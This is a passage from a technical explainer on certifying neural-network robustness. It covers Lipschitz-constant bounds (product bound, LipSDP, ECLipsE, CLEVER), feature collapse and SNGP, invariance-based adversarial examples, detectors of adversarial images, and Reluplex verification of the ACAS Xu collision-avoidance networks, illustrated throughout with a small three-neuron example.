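In four of the six rows, the supposed upper bound is up to a fifth lower than a ratio computed from two actual inputs, so the two numbers cannot both be right for the same function. Dölz and colleagues conclude that ECLipsE underestimates the constant for these networks. They note that it had fallen back on its faster variant, but they do not trace the cause. The fault could be in the method's implementation or in the comparison, for example if the two programs scaled the inputs differently or if rounding inflated the ratio for two nearly identical inputs. Until the cause is known, the ECLipsE figures for these four networks are not safe to use in a certificate, because a constant that is too small gives a certified radius that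 is too large.

### Ratios from layer to layer

A network's distance ratio for a pair of inputs is the product of its layers' ratios. For the inputs 1.5 and 3, the three neurons output (1.5, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which are 1.80 apart, so the first layer has a ratio of 1.2. The network's final outputs are 4.5 apart, so the output layer has a ratio of 2.5 and the whole network has a ratio of 1.2 × 2.5 = 3.

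In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) examined where this growth happens when an attacker alters an image. They compared each clean image with its attacked version, squared the distance at every layer and divided it by the number of entries in that layer, then took the ratio from one layer to the next. They used random crops, flips and noise to set a limit for each layer. Across twelve combinations of network and data set, at least one layer exceeded its limit for 87.5 percent of attacked images and 3.6 percent of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest ratio accounted for 70 percent of the total across layers.

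A detector in use has no clean version to compare with, so Yun and colleagues built two substitutes:

- Small auxiliary networks try to reconstruct the earlier layers' outputs from the last hidden layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers count as suspicious.
- The detector slightly transforms the image and divides the change in the prediction by the change in the hidden layers.

On CIFAR-10, a score combining the two had an AUC of 99.99 percent against AutoAttack. (The AUC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one.) That attack did not try to evade the detector. When the attacker also tried to lower the detection score, and the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of clean images, the attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 77 to 79 percent of the images the classifier had originally got right. With an adversarially trained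 classifier, this fell to about 7 percent. Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain to be tried. They also found that after a severe distribution shift, the detector flags too many harmless images until its threshold is reset using data from the new source.

In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers whose features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, can move enormous distances when the input changes slightly. In their attack model, the attacker can move the features any distance along a randomly chosen line. They proved that a classifier that must always answer will then fail with significant probability on at least one class. A classifier that can decline to answer may do much better. Their classifier finds the nearest training example in feature space and abstains if it is too far away. On CIFAR-10, the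 attack succeeded on every image against an ordinary linear output layer, but on only 4.8 percent against their best version, which abstained on 3.3 percent of clean images. These figures are for attacks on the features, and Balcan and colleagues call their attack model an abstraction.

### Feature collapse

Abstaining on inputs far from the training data works only if unusual inputs also have unusual features. A distance ratio can be too small for this purpose. In the three-neuron network, the inputs −0.5 and 0.5 produce different activations, (0, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0), but the output layer maps both to a score of 0.5, so their ratio is 0. If the two inputs should have different answers, nothing computed from the score alone can tell them apart.

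Researchers call it feature collapse when hidden layers lose differences in this way. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that inputs unlike any training example can have the same features as familiar inputs, so a detector based on feature distance treats them as familiar. Ordinary training encourages some collapse because classification doesn't require distinguishing between members of a class. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates the problem to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in the network.

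A two-sided limit on the ratio rules this out. For a hidden mapping h, it requires

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with L₁ greater than zero. The upper limit is an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The lower limit forces different inputs to have different features. It applies to the features rather than the scores, which should stay nearly the same within a class.

### SNGP and the two-sided ratio

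*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) builds this constraint into a method called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP uses residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x to give h(x) = x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α < 1, the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, so the block's ratio lies between 1 − α and 1 + α. For a chain of n blocks, the ratio lies between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ.

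SNGP uses spectral normalization to keep α small. During training, it estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if that estimate exceeds a set limit. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. An ordinary output layer can instead become more confident farther from the data. For example, the three-neuron network's score of −5 at x = 3 converts to 99.3 percent confidence in the negative class, although there are no training data nearby.

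Liu and colleagues trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of other kinds of object). They repeated the test with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
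|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Ten networks averaged | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

SNGP did best in every column, with almost the same accuracy as the ordinary network and about a sixth of the running time of the ten-network average. After training on CIFAR-10, either of its two parts alone brought most of the improvement on SVHN, but after training on CIFAR-100, only the combination helped.

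It is less clear that SNGP works because of the two-sided ratio. The theoretical limits on the ratio become very loose in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and twelve blocks, they are about 0.0002 and 130. The proof also requires α below 1, and networks may not meet this condition in practice. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP does not constrain batch normalization layers, which rescale the features. In trained networks, these layers had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, so the proof does not cover such networks.

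Later experiments on the normalization step have had mixed results. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), normalization made little difference to detecting unfamiliar images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the AUC on SVHN was 94.5 percent without it and 94.1 percent with it. That experiment let each layer stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, again more than the proof allows. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) used a design whose ratio limits can be set directly. Adding this design to another uncertainty method, trained on pictures of clothing, raised the AUC for recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar from 86.2 to 89.6 percent.

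Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on tables of real inputs with artificial outputs, for which they could compute the correct uncertainty. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to it. They also caution that success at spotting unfamiliar inputs does not show that a method's uncertainty estimates are correct.

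Even a network that satisfied both limits would preserve only the distance used to define them. Spectral normalization controls L2 distance between pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that the constraint usually leads to features that reflect meaning, but their proof does not cover this. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

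### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An attacker can also exploit ratios that are too small. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input whose true class has changed while the network's output has not. If the true class in the three-neuron example changed at x = 0, then −0.2 would be such an example for 0.2, because the network gives both inputs a score of 0.8.

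To construct these examples for images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier they could run backwards. Its final layer has as many entries as the image. The first entries are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining entries from another and computed the image that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores for all thousand ImageNet classes. The classifier's error rate was similar to that of standard networks of the time, and a gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence about the class once some of it is enough.

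These changes had no size limit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small ones, within the distances over which robust classifiers guarantee the same answer. For each MNIST digit, they found the closest training image of another class, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within an L-infinity limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new class for 37 percent of the automatically altered digits and 88 percent of those altered by hand.

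A limit of 0.4 is very large for MNIST because it lets an attacker turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6. At 0.5, every digit could become the same uniform grey. One published classifier had a certified accuracy of 87 percent at 0.4. On the automatic examples, its answers matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but the new human labels only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade examples, they matched the human labels 12 percent of the time. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed the same answer even for images in which the digit had changed.

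A smaller radius does not fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned, so around some images a radius small enough to exclude every change of class also excludes changes that preserve the class but might still fool the network, while a larger radius requires the same answer for images of different classes. They proved that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would let one classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

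In their experiments, networks trained to withstand larger perturbations agreed with people less often on these examples. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. The evidence comes mainly from MNIST, the only data set on which networks could then withstand such large perturbations. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues points to the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the much smaller limit of 8/255.

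## AlexNet, LipSDP and CLEVER: the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

A distance ratio between two sampled inputs gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a certificate needs an upper bound. An upper bound must hold even for untested inputs, so it has to come from the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds for AlexNet in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples.

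### The product bound

A neural network alternates linear layers with activation functions such as ReLU. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector. The constant vector cancels when one compares two inputs, so the layer's outputs differ by W(x − x′). The operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and it is the layer's Lipschitz constant in L2. ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. A change in the input therefore grows by a factor of at most ‖W₁‖ in the first linear layer, at most ‖W₂‖ in the next, and so on:

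L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

This product bound is easy to compute because it needs only one number per layer. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extended it to any function built from simple steps. The constants multiply along a chain of steps and add where two branches are summed. Some activation functions have a constant below 1. Luo and colleagues point out that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, although earlier work gave it as 1. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but makes it four times larger for each sigmoid layer.

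Szegedy and colleagues obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, without counting the network's normalization layers. With that constant, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.000009, far less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record in a single pixel. Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million for another trained copy of AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that such large bounds don't show that adversarial examples exist.

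In the three-neuron network, the weights into the neurons are w = (1, −1, 1) and the weights out of them are v = (−1, −1, −3). Their norms are √3 and √11, so the product bound is 5.74. At x = 0.2, where the score is 0.8, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.139. The true Lipschitz constant is 4, which would certify a radius of 0.2.

### Why the product is too large

The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. In the three-neuron network, any change in x produces a change along (1, −1, 1) before the ReLUs, but the output layer responds most strongly to changes along (1, 1, 3).

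The ReLUs can bring the two directions closer by removing entries, but only to a limited extent. Let σ be 1 for a neuron that is on (its ReLU has a positive input) and 0 for one that is off. The slope of the score is then the sum of σ × v × w over the three neurons:

slope = −σ₁ + σ₂ − 3σ₃.

Of the eight on/off patterns, the steepest has the first and third neurons on and the second off. Its slope is −4, which is the network's slope beyond x = 2, so no pattern is as steep as 5.74.

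In deep networks, this loss occurs at every activation layer. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case where each weight matrix stretches one direction far more than all others and these directions are random. Even the activation pattern that stretches inputs most then keeps only about 1/π of the product at each activation layer, so with five linear layers the product is about 100 times too large. Their SeqLip method uses this result by cutting the network between consecutive activation layers and searching for the pattern that stretches inputs most at each one.

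They also trained small networks with two inputs, for which a fine grid of inputs gives a good approximation of the true constant.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gradient on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is five times too large with four layers and more than a thousand times too large with ten. SeqLip removes only part of the excess, lowering the figure for AlexNet from 36 million to 5.45 million. For wide layers, it searches the patterns greedily and may miss the worst one. Its result could therefore be too small, so it is not a proven bound. The *ECLipsE* paper leaves SeqLip out of its comparisons for this reason.

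### Computing the exact constant is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is hard even for a network that adds up the outputs of n ReLU neurons. The gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on there. If these vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors. There are 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Scaman and Virmaux showed that finding the subset with the longest sum is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a known NP-hard problem.

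The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out exact answers for particular networks. But it explains why researchers have mostly looked for better upper bounds.

### LipSDP: a bound from the slope of ReLU

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known of these. It treats all layers together, so it can account for the misalignment that the product leaves out.

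The derivation starts with a single ReLU. Take two inputs to it and let Δz be the difference between them and Δa the difference between the two outputs. The slope of ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so Δa lies between 0 and Δz. One can write this as a single inequality:

Δa (Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one input, one hidden layer and one score. If the input changes by Δx, the input to neuron i changes by wᵢΔx, and the score changes by Δf, the sum of vᵢΔaᵢ. The aim is to find a number ρ such that (Δf)² ≤ ρ(Δx)² always holds, because √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers tᵢ such that

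(Δf)² − ρ(Δx)² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δaᵢ (wᵢΔx − Δaᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δaᵢ, including combinations the network can't produce. For changes that it can produce, every term in the sum is at least zero. The first two terms together must then be zero or negative, which is the desired inequality.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δx and the Δaᵢ. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, its coefficients form the matrix

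[[−ρ, wᵀT], [Tw, −2T + vvᵀ]].

The expression is never positive if and only if this matrix is negative semidefinite, meaning it has no positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ for which suitable multipliers exist is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

For the three-neuron network, ρ = 16 and T = diag(4, 4, 12) satisfy the condition. One can check this by hand, because the left-hand side then equals

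−(4Δx − Δa₁ + Δa₂ − 3Δa₃)² − 6(Δa₁ − Δa₃)² − 6(Δa₂)²,

which is never positive. Hence L ≤ √16 = 4. This is the exact constant, and it certifies a radius of 0.2 at x = 0.2. The expression reaches zero when Δa₁ and Δa₃ equal Δx and Δa₂ is zero, which is how the neurons behave beyond x = 2.

LipSDP can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is just x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP returns 2. Its inequalities constrain each neuron separately, so they allow both to have slope 1 at once, which no input can cause.

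For deeper networks, the matrix has a block for every layer, and the computation time depends on the number of multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron, the version above, has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. On the three-neuron network, LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of (√33 + 3)/2 ≈ 4.37 and certifies a radius of 0.183.

### An unsound variant and an unreliable comparison

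Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds constraints between pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate version, but it is not sound. *ECLipsE* cites a counterexample that Pauli and colleagues published in 2021 and treats only the other two versions as valid.

The extra constraints fail because they require the difference between two neurons' output changes to lie between zero and the difference between their input changes, which is not always true. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1, while another neuron's input rises from −2 to −0.5, so its output stays at 0. The output changes differ by 1 and the input changes by −0.5, which breaks the constraint. An optimisation that excludes changes the network can make may return a bound below the true constant.

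The evidence that LipSDP is tight also has a problem. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its bounds for MNIST classifiers almost coincide with the true constants, but they didn't compute the true constants. They compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. That norm is the Lipschitz constant of the network with every ReLU on, which may not happen for any input. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the norm is 2 but the true constant is 1. LipSDP-Neuron can never return less than this norm, so a close match shows that the bound is near the lowest value the method can give, and the true constant may be lower.

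The same paper found lower LipSDP bounds in MNIST networks with one hidden layer after two kinds of robust training. As the researchers trained for larger perturbations, the bounds fell further, but so did accuracy.

Running time is the main practical limit of LipSDP. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one with a hidden layer of 3,000. To handle a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. This also took about 12 minutes, but each split makes the result less accurate because multiplying bounds loses accuracy, as it does in the product bound.

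### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

*ECLipsE* avoids most of this cost without cutting the network. Each layer in LipSDP's large matrix interacts only with its neighbours, so one can check the condition by working through the layers in order. A matrix M carries the necessary information forward:

M₀ = I,  Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ.

Here Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the multipliers of layer i, scaled differently from T. If every Mᵢ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ is a valid bound.

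This decomposition is exact, but the algorithm's choice of multipliers is approximate. LipSDP optimises all the multipliers together, whereas ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers without accounting for layers beyond the next one. A poor choice loosens the bound but leaves it valid. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes a single multiplier per layer from a formula, so it needs no semidefinite program. For n hidden layers of m neurons, computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

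The next table gives the paper's results for randomly generated networks with 50 layers. Each bound is a fraction of the product bound.

| Neurons per layer | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.379 (83 s) | 0.382 (17 s) | 0.619 (24 s) | 0.621 (0.006 s) |
| 40 | 0.525 (499 s) | 0.527 (28 s) | 0.730 (216 s) | 0.735 (0.04 s) |
| 60 | over 15 min | 0.650 (46 s) | 0.808 (692 s) | 0.810 (0.06 s) |

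The bounds from ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast are less than 1 percent looser than those from the LipSDP versions they replace. They improve only modestly on the product bound, though, and the improvement shrinks as the layers get wider. With 1,000 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds and its bound was 91 percent of the product bound. If a product bound is thousands of times too large, an improvement of this size makes little difference to the certificates.

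The three-neuron network has one hidden layer, so looking one layer ahead covers the whole network, and ECLipsE gives the exact value of 4. ECLipsE-Fast gives √21. The table below lists the global bounds with the radii they certify at x = 0.2.

| Method | Bound on the constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 5.74 | 0.139 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 4.58 | 0.175 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 4.37 | 0.183 |
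| LipSDP-Neuron and ECLipsE | 4 | 0.2 |

Rounding could make a computed bound too small, as four seemed to be in the comparison by Dölz and colleagues. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), who also developed ECLipsE, note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that semidefinite programming software sometimes stops at an inaccurate solution because of rounding. Their newer algorithm tests each layer's solution against the matrix condition and switches to a simpler method if the test fails. It is not known whether rounding caused the four discrepancies.

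Other recent work has focused on speed. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses Lipschitz bounds to study the stability of systems controlled by neural networks. It notes that newer variants of ECLipsE-Fast often give tighter bounds than the original, and it describes EP-LipSDP, which restates LipSDP as a problem about eigenvalues with the same optimal bound. All these methods remain much harder to scale than the product bound, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

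### Local constants

Because of the steep region beyond x = 2, even the exact global constant certifies only a quarter of the true distance at x = 0.2. A local constant for a ball of radius R can certify a larger radius, but at most R.

The certified radius depends on the choice of R. With R = 0.1, the local constant is 1, but the cap limits the certified radius to 0.1. Any R from 0.8 to 1.8 gives the full 0.8. Beyond 1.8, the ball includes part of the steep region, so the constant jumps to 4 and the certified radius drops to 0.2.

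A ReLU network is linear on each region where the on/off pattern stays the same. The exact local constant for a single score is therefore the largest gradient norm among the linear pieces that the ball touches. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, find it with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Linear constraints tie these variables to the input, so the search covers only patterns that occur within the ball and excludes impossible ones, like the one that made LipSDP overestimate the constant of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

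The method measures distance with the L1 or L-infinity norm. Multiplying an L2 bound on the Lipschitz constant by √d, where d is the number of inputs, gives a bound for L-infinity, but this makes the certified radius 28 times smaller for an image with 784 pixels. Computing the constant directly in the required norm can therefore be worth the extra effort.

Branch and bound can also compute the Lipschitz constant exactly. It computes a rough upper bound for the whole region, then picks a neuron that could be on or off in that region and splits the problem into those two cases. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the case has a single gradient and therefore an exact constant. The search can discard any case whose upper bound is below a value it has already found. *ExLipBaB* (2026) applies this approach to networks with piecewise linear activation functions, and it gives the exact global constant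 if the starting region is the whole input space. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a related method that returns both an upper and a lower bound if stopped early, so the user can see how much uncertainty remains.

In the three-neuron network with R = 2, the ball runs from −1.8 to 2.2. All three neurons are undecided at first, and the slope formula allows slopes from −4 to 1. If the third neuron is on, x must be above 2, so the first neuron is on, the second is off and the slope is −4. If the third neuron is off, the slope is at most 1 in absolute value. The exact constant is therefore 4. Real networks can need an enormous number of splits, because the number of possible patterns doubles with each undecided neuron.

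*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that one can compute the local Lipschitz constant to any accuracy in polynomial time if the radius is small enough. If no neuron switches anywhere in the ball, the network is linear there, and a single gradient gives the constant. For large regions, methods that compute each neuron's range in turn become uninformative.

### Local bounds without an exact search

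Xu and Sivaranjani adapted ECLipsE to local regions, each a ball around an input. Their algorithm evaluates the network at the centre of the ball and bounds how far each neuron's input can move from its value there. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball and slope 0 if it stays negative, so only the remaining neurons need the full range from 0 to 1. The algorithm does this one layer at a time and uses the tighter slope ranges when it bounds the next layer.

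At x = 0.2 with R = 1, the third neuron's input is −1.8 at the centre and at most −0.8 within distance R, so that neuron stays off. The slope condition for the other two neurons gives a Lipschitz constant of 1, which certifies the full 0.8.

The gains can be very large in deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani generated a 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, for which the product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the centre of their test region was 0.0015. As they shrank the region, the bound from the most accurate version of their algorithm dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and came close to 0.0015 at smaller radii. No valid bound can be lower than the gradient norm at the centre, so the bound was nearly exact at those radii. However, the network had random weights and was almost flat near the centre of the region.

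A test on trained networks gave a smaller gain. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, trained to keep its gradients small, the product bound was 236, and the local bounds raised the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14. Compared with an ordinarily trained classifier, this one had smaller local constants and fewer errors under attack at every radius Xu and Sivaranjani tried. This is limited evidence that local constants track robustness, because the comparison covered only two networks and used only 20 sampled points for the constants.

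A local bound must be recomputed for every input, while a single global constant applies to all inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions, where local and global bounds are close.

Tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant can't help if the constant itself is large. Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary training does nothing to enlarge certificates, so some researchers build networks with a small constant from the start.

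### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the local Lipschitz constant to avoid the computation needed to prove a bound. It works for large image classifiers because it needs only gradients, which any deep-learning library can compute.

CLEVER draws random points in a ball of radius R around an input x. At each point, it computes the gradient norm of the predicted class's lead over a rival class. The largest norm in a sample is usually below the true maximum, so Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory to correct for this. Under certain conditions, the maximum of a large random sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Only one of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper limit. The gradient norms in the ball also have a finite upper limit, which is the local Lipschitz constant.

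The algorithm therefore draws many batches of points, usually 500 batches of 1,024, and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 maxima and takes the fitted upper limit as its estimate of the constant. The score for that rival is

the smaller of (lead over the rival) / (estimated constant) and R.

The smallest score over all rivals estimates a radius within which no adversarial example exists.

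Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The scores broadly agreed with the sizes of the adversarial perturbations that strong attacks found. Networks with defensive distillation scored higher than undefended ones. Distillation can't raise the score just by scaling up a network's outputs, because CLEVER divides the lead by the lead's gradient and the scaling factor cancels.

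Even when it agrees with attack results, the CLEVER score is not a certificate. The fitted curve can correct for a sample that falls slightly short of the maximum, but not for a steep region that none of the samples reached.

For the three-neuron network, the steep part within a ball of radius 2 around 0.2 runs from 2 to 2.2, which is 5 percent of the ball. With 50 uniform samples, the probability of missing it is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent. A smooth curve can't sensibly fit slopes that are all of size 1 or 4, so suppose we take the largest sampled slope as the estimated constant. If at least one sample lands in the steep part, the estimate is 4 and the score is 0.2. Otherwise, the estimate is 1 and the score is 0.8. Missing the steep part does no harm here, because it lies past the boundary and the true distance is 0.8.

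CLEVER normally uses about half a million samples, which would certainly find a region that fills 5 percent of the ball, but in high dimensions the regions that matter can be far smaller. Suppose a network with 784 inputs becomes steep once the input moves a fifth of the ball's radius in one particular direction. The steep region then fills less than a hundred-millionth of the ball, and half a million uniform samples would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who follows the gradient in that direction could still reach it.

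### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case in which missing the steep parts causes a serious error. If the score is shaped like a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, the sampled gradients are all zero. CLEVER then estimates that the score is constant within the ball and returns the largest value it can, R, although the network may have an adversarial example much closer to the input. The same gradient masking makes many attacks fail. Goodfellow argued that CLEVER is also vulnerable to it, because CLEVER only estimates a lower bound and the estimate can be too high.

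Rounding the three-neuron network's input to the nearest hundredth turns the network into such a staircase. Starting from an input of 0.2, the predicted class then changes at 0.995, a distance of 0.795. Every sampled slope is zero, so CLEVER with R = 1.5 returns 1.5, almost twice the true distance.

The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover a staircase with true jumps, because such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant. But the objection still holds if very steep ramps replace the jumps, which makes the constant finite. If the ramps together take up a billionth of the input range, half a million random samples have only about a 0.05 percent chance of including a point on a ramp.

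Weng and colleagues replied later in 2018 in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They computed gradients using a smooth substitute for operations such as rounding, a technique borrowed from the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, and demonstrated it on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. In the rounded three-neuron network, computing the gradients as if rounding left the input unchanged makes the slopes 1 again and gives a score of 0.8, still slightly above the true distance of 0.795.

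The substitute works only if the evaluator has noticed the masking and knows which operation causes it. It therefore makes CLEVER more reliable for known kinds of masking, but the score is still an estimate that can exceed the true distance.

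## ACAS Xu and the verification competition: proofs from bounds on every neuron

A Lipschitz bound summarises a network's sensitivity in one number. Formal verification instead bounds the values each neuron can take over a given set of inputs, and uses those bounds to prove a statement about the output. The statement can be that the answer stays the same near an input, as in a certificate, or that the output follows a rule for a particular task, such as when an aircraft must turn.

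### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. During development it looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest.

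Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a wrong answer at an untested input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that can. Given a network and a rule, it either finds an input that breaks the rule, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. The table shows seven of the ten rules checked in the paper.

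| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 broken | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
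| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | broken | 11 hours |

A network can break a rule without being faulty. The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the last rule exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown. The developers planned to retrain the network.

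Katz and colleagues also tested whether small L-infinity perturbations could change the advice at five inputs. Because Reluplex returns either a proof or a counterexample, a binary search over the radius can find the minimum adversarial distance to any precision. For one input, this distance is between 0.025 and 0.05. Larger radii usually took much longer to check. At another input, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours for 0.1.

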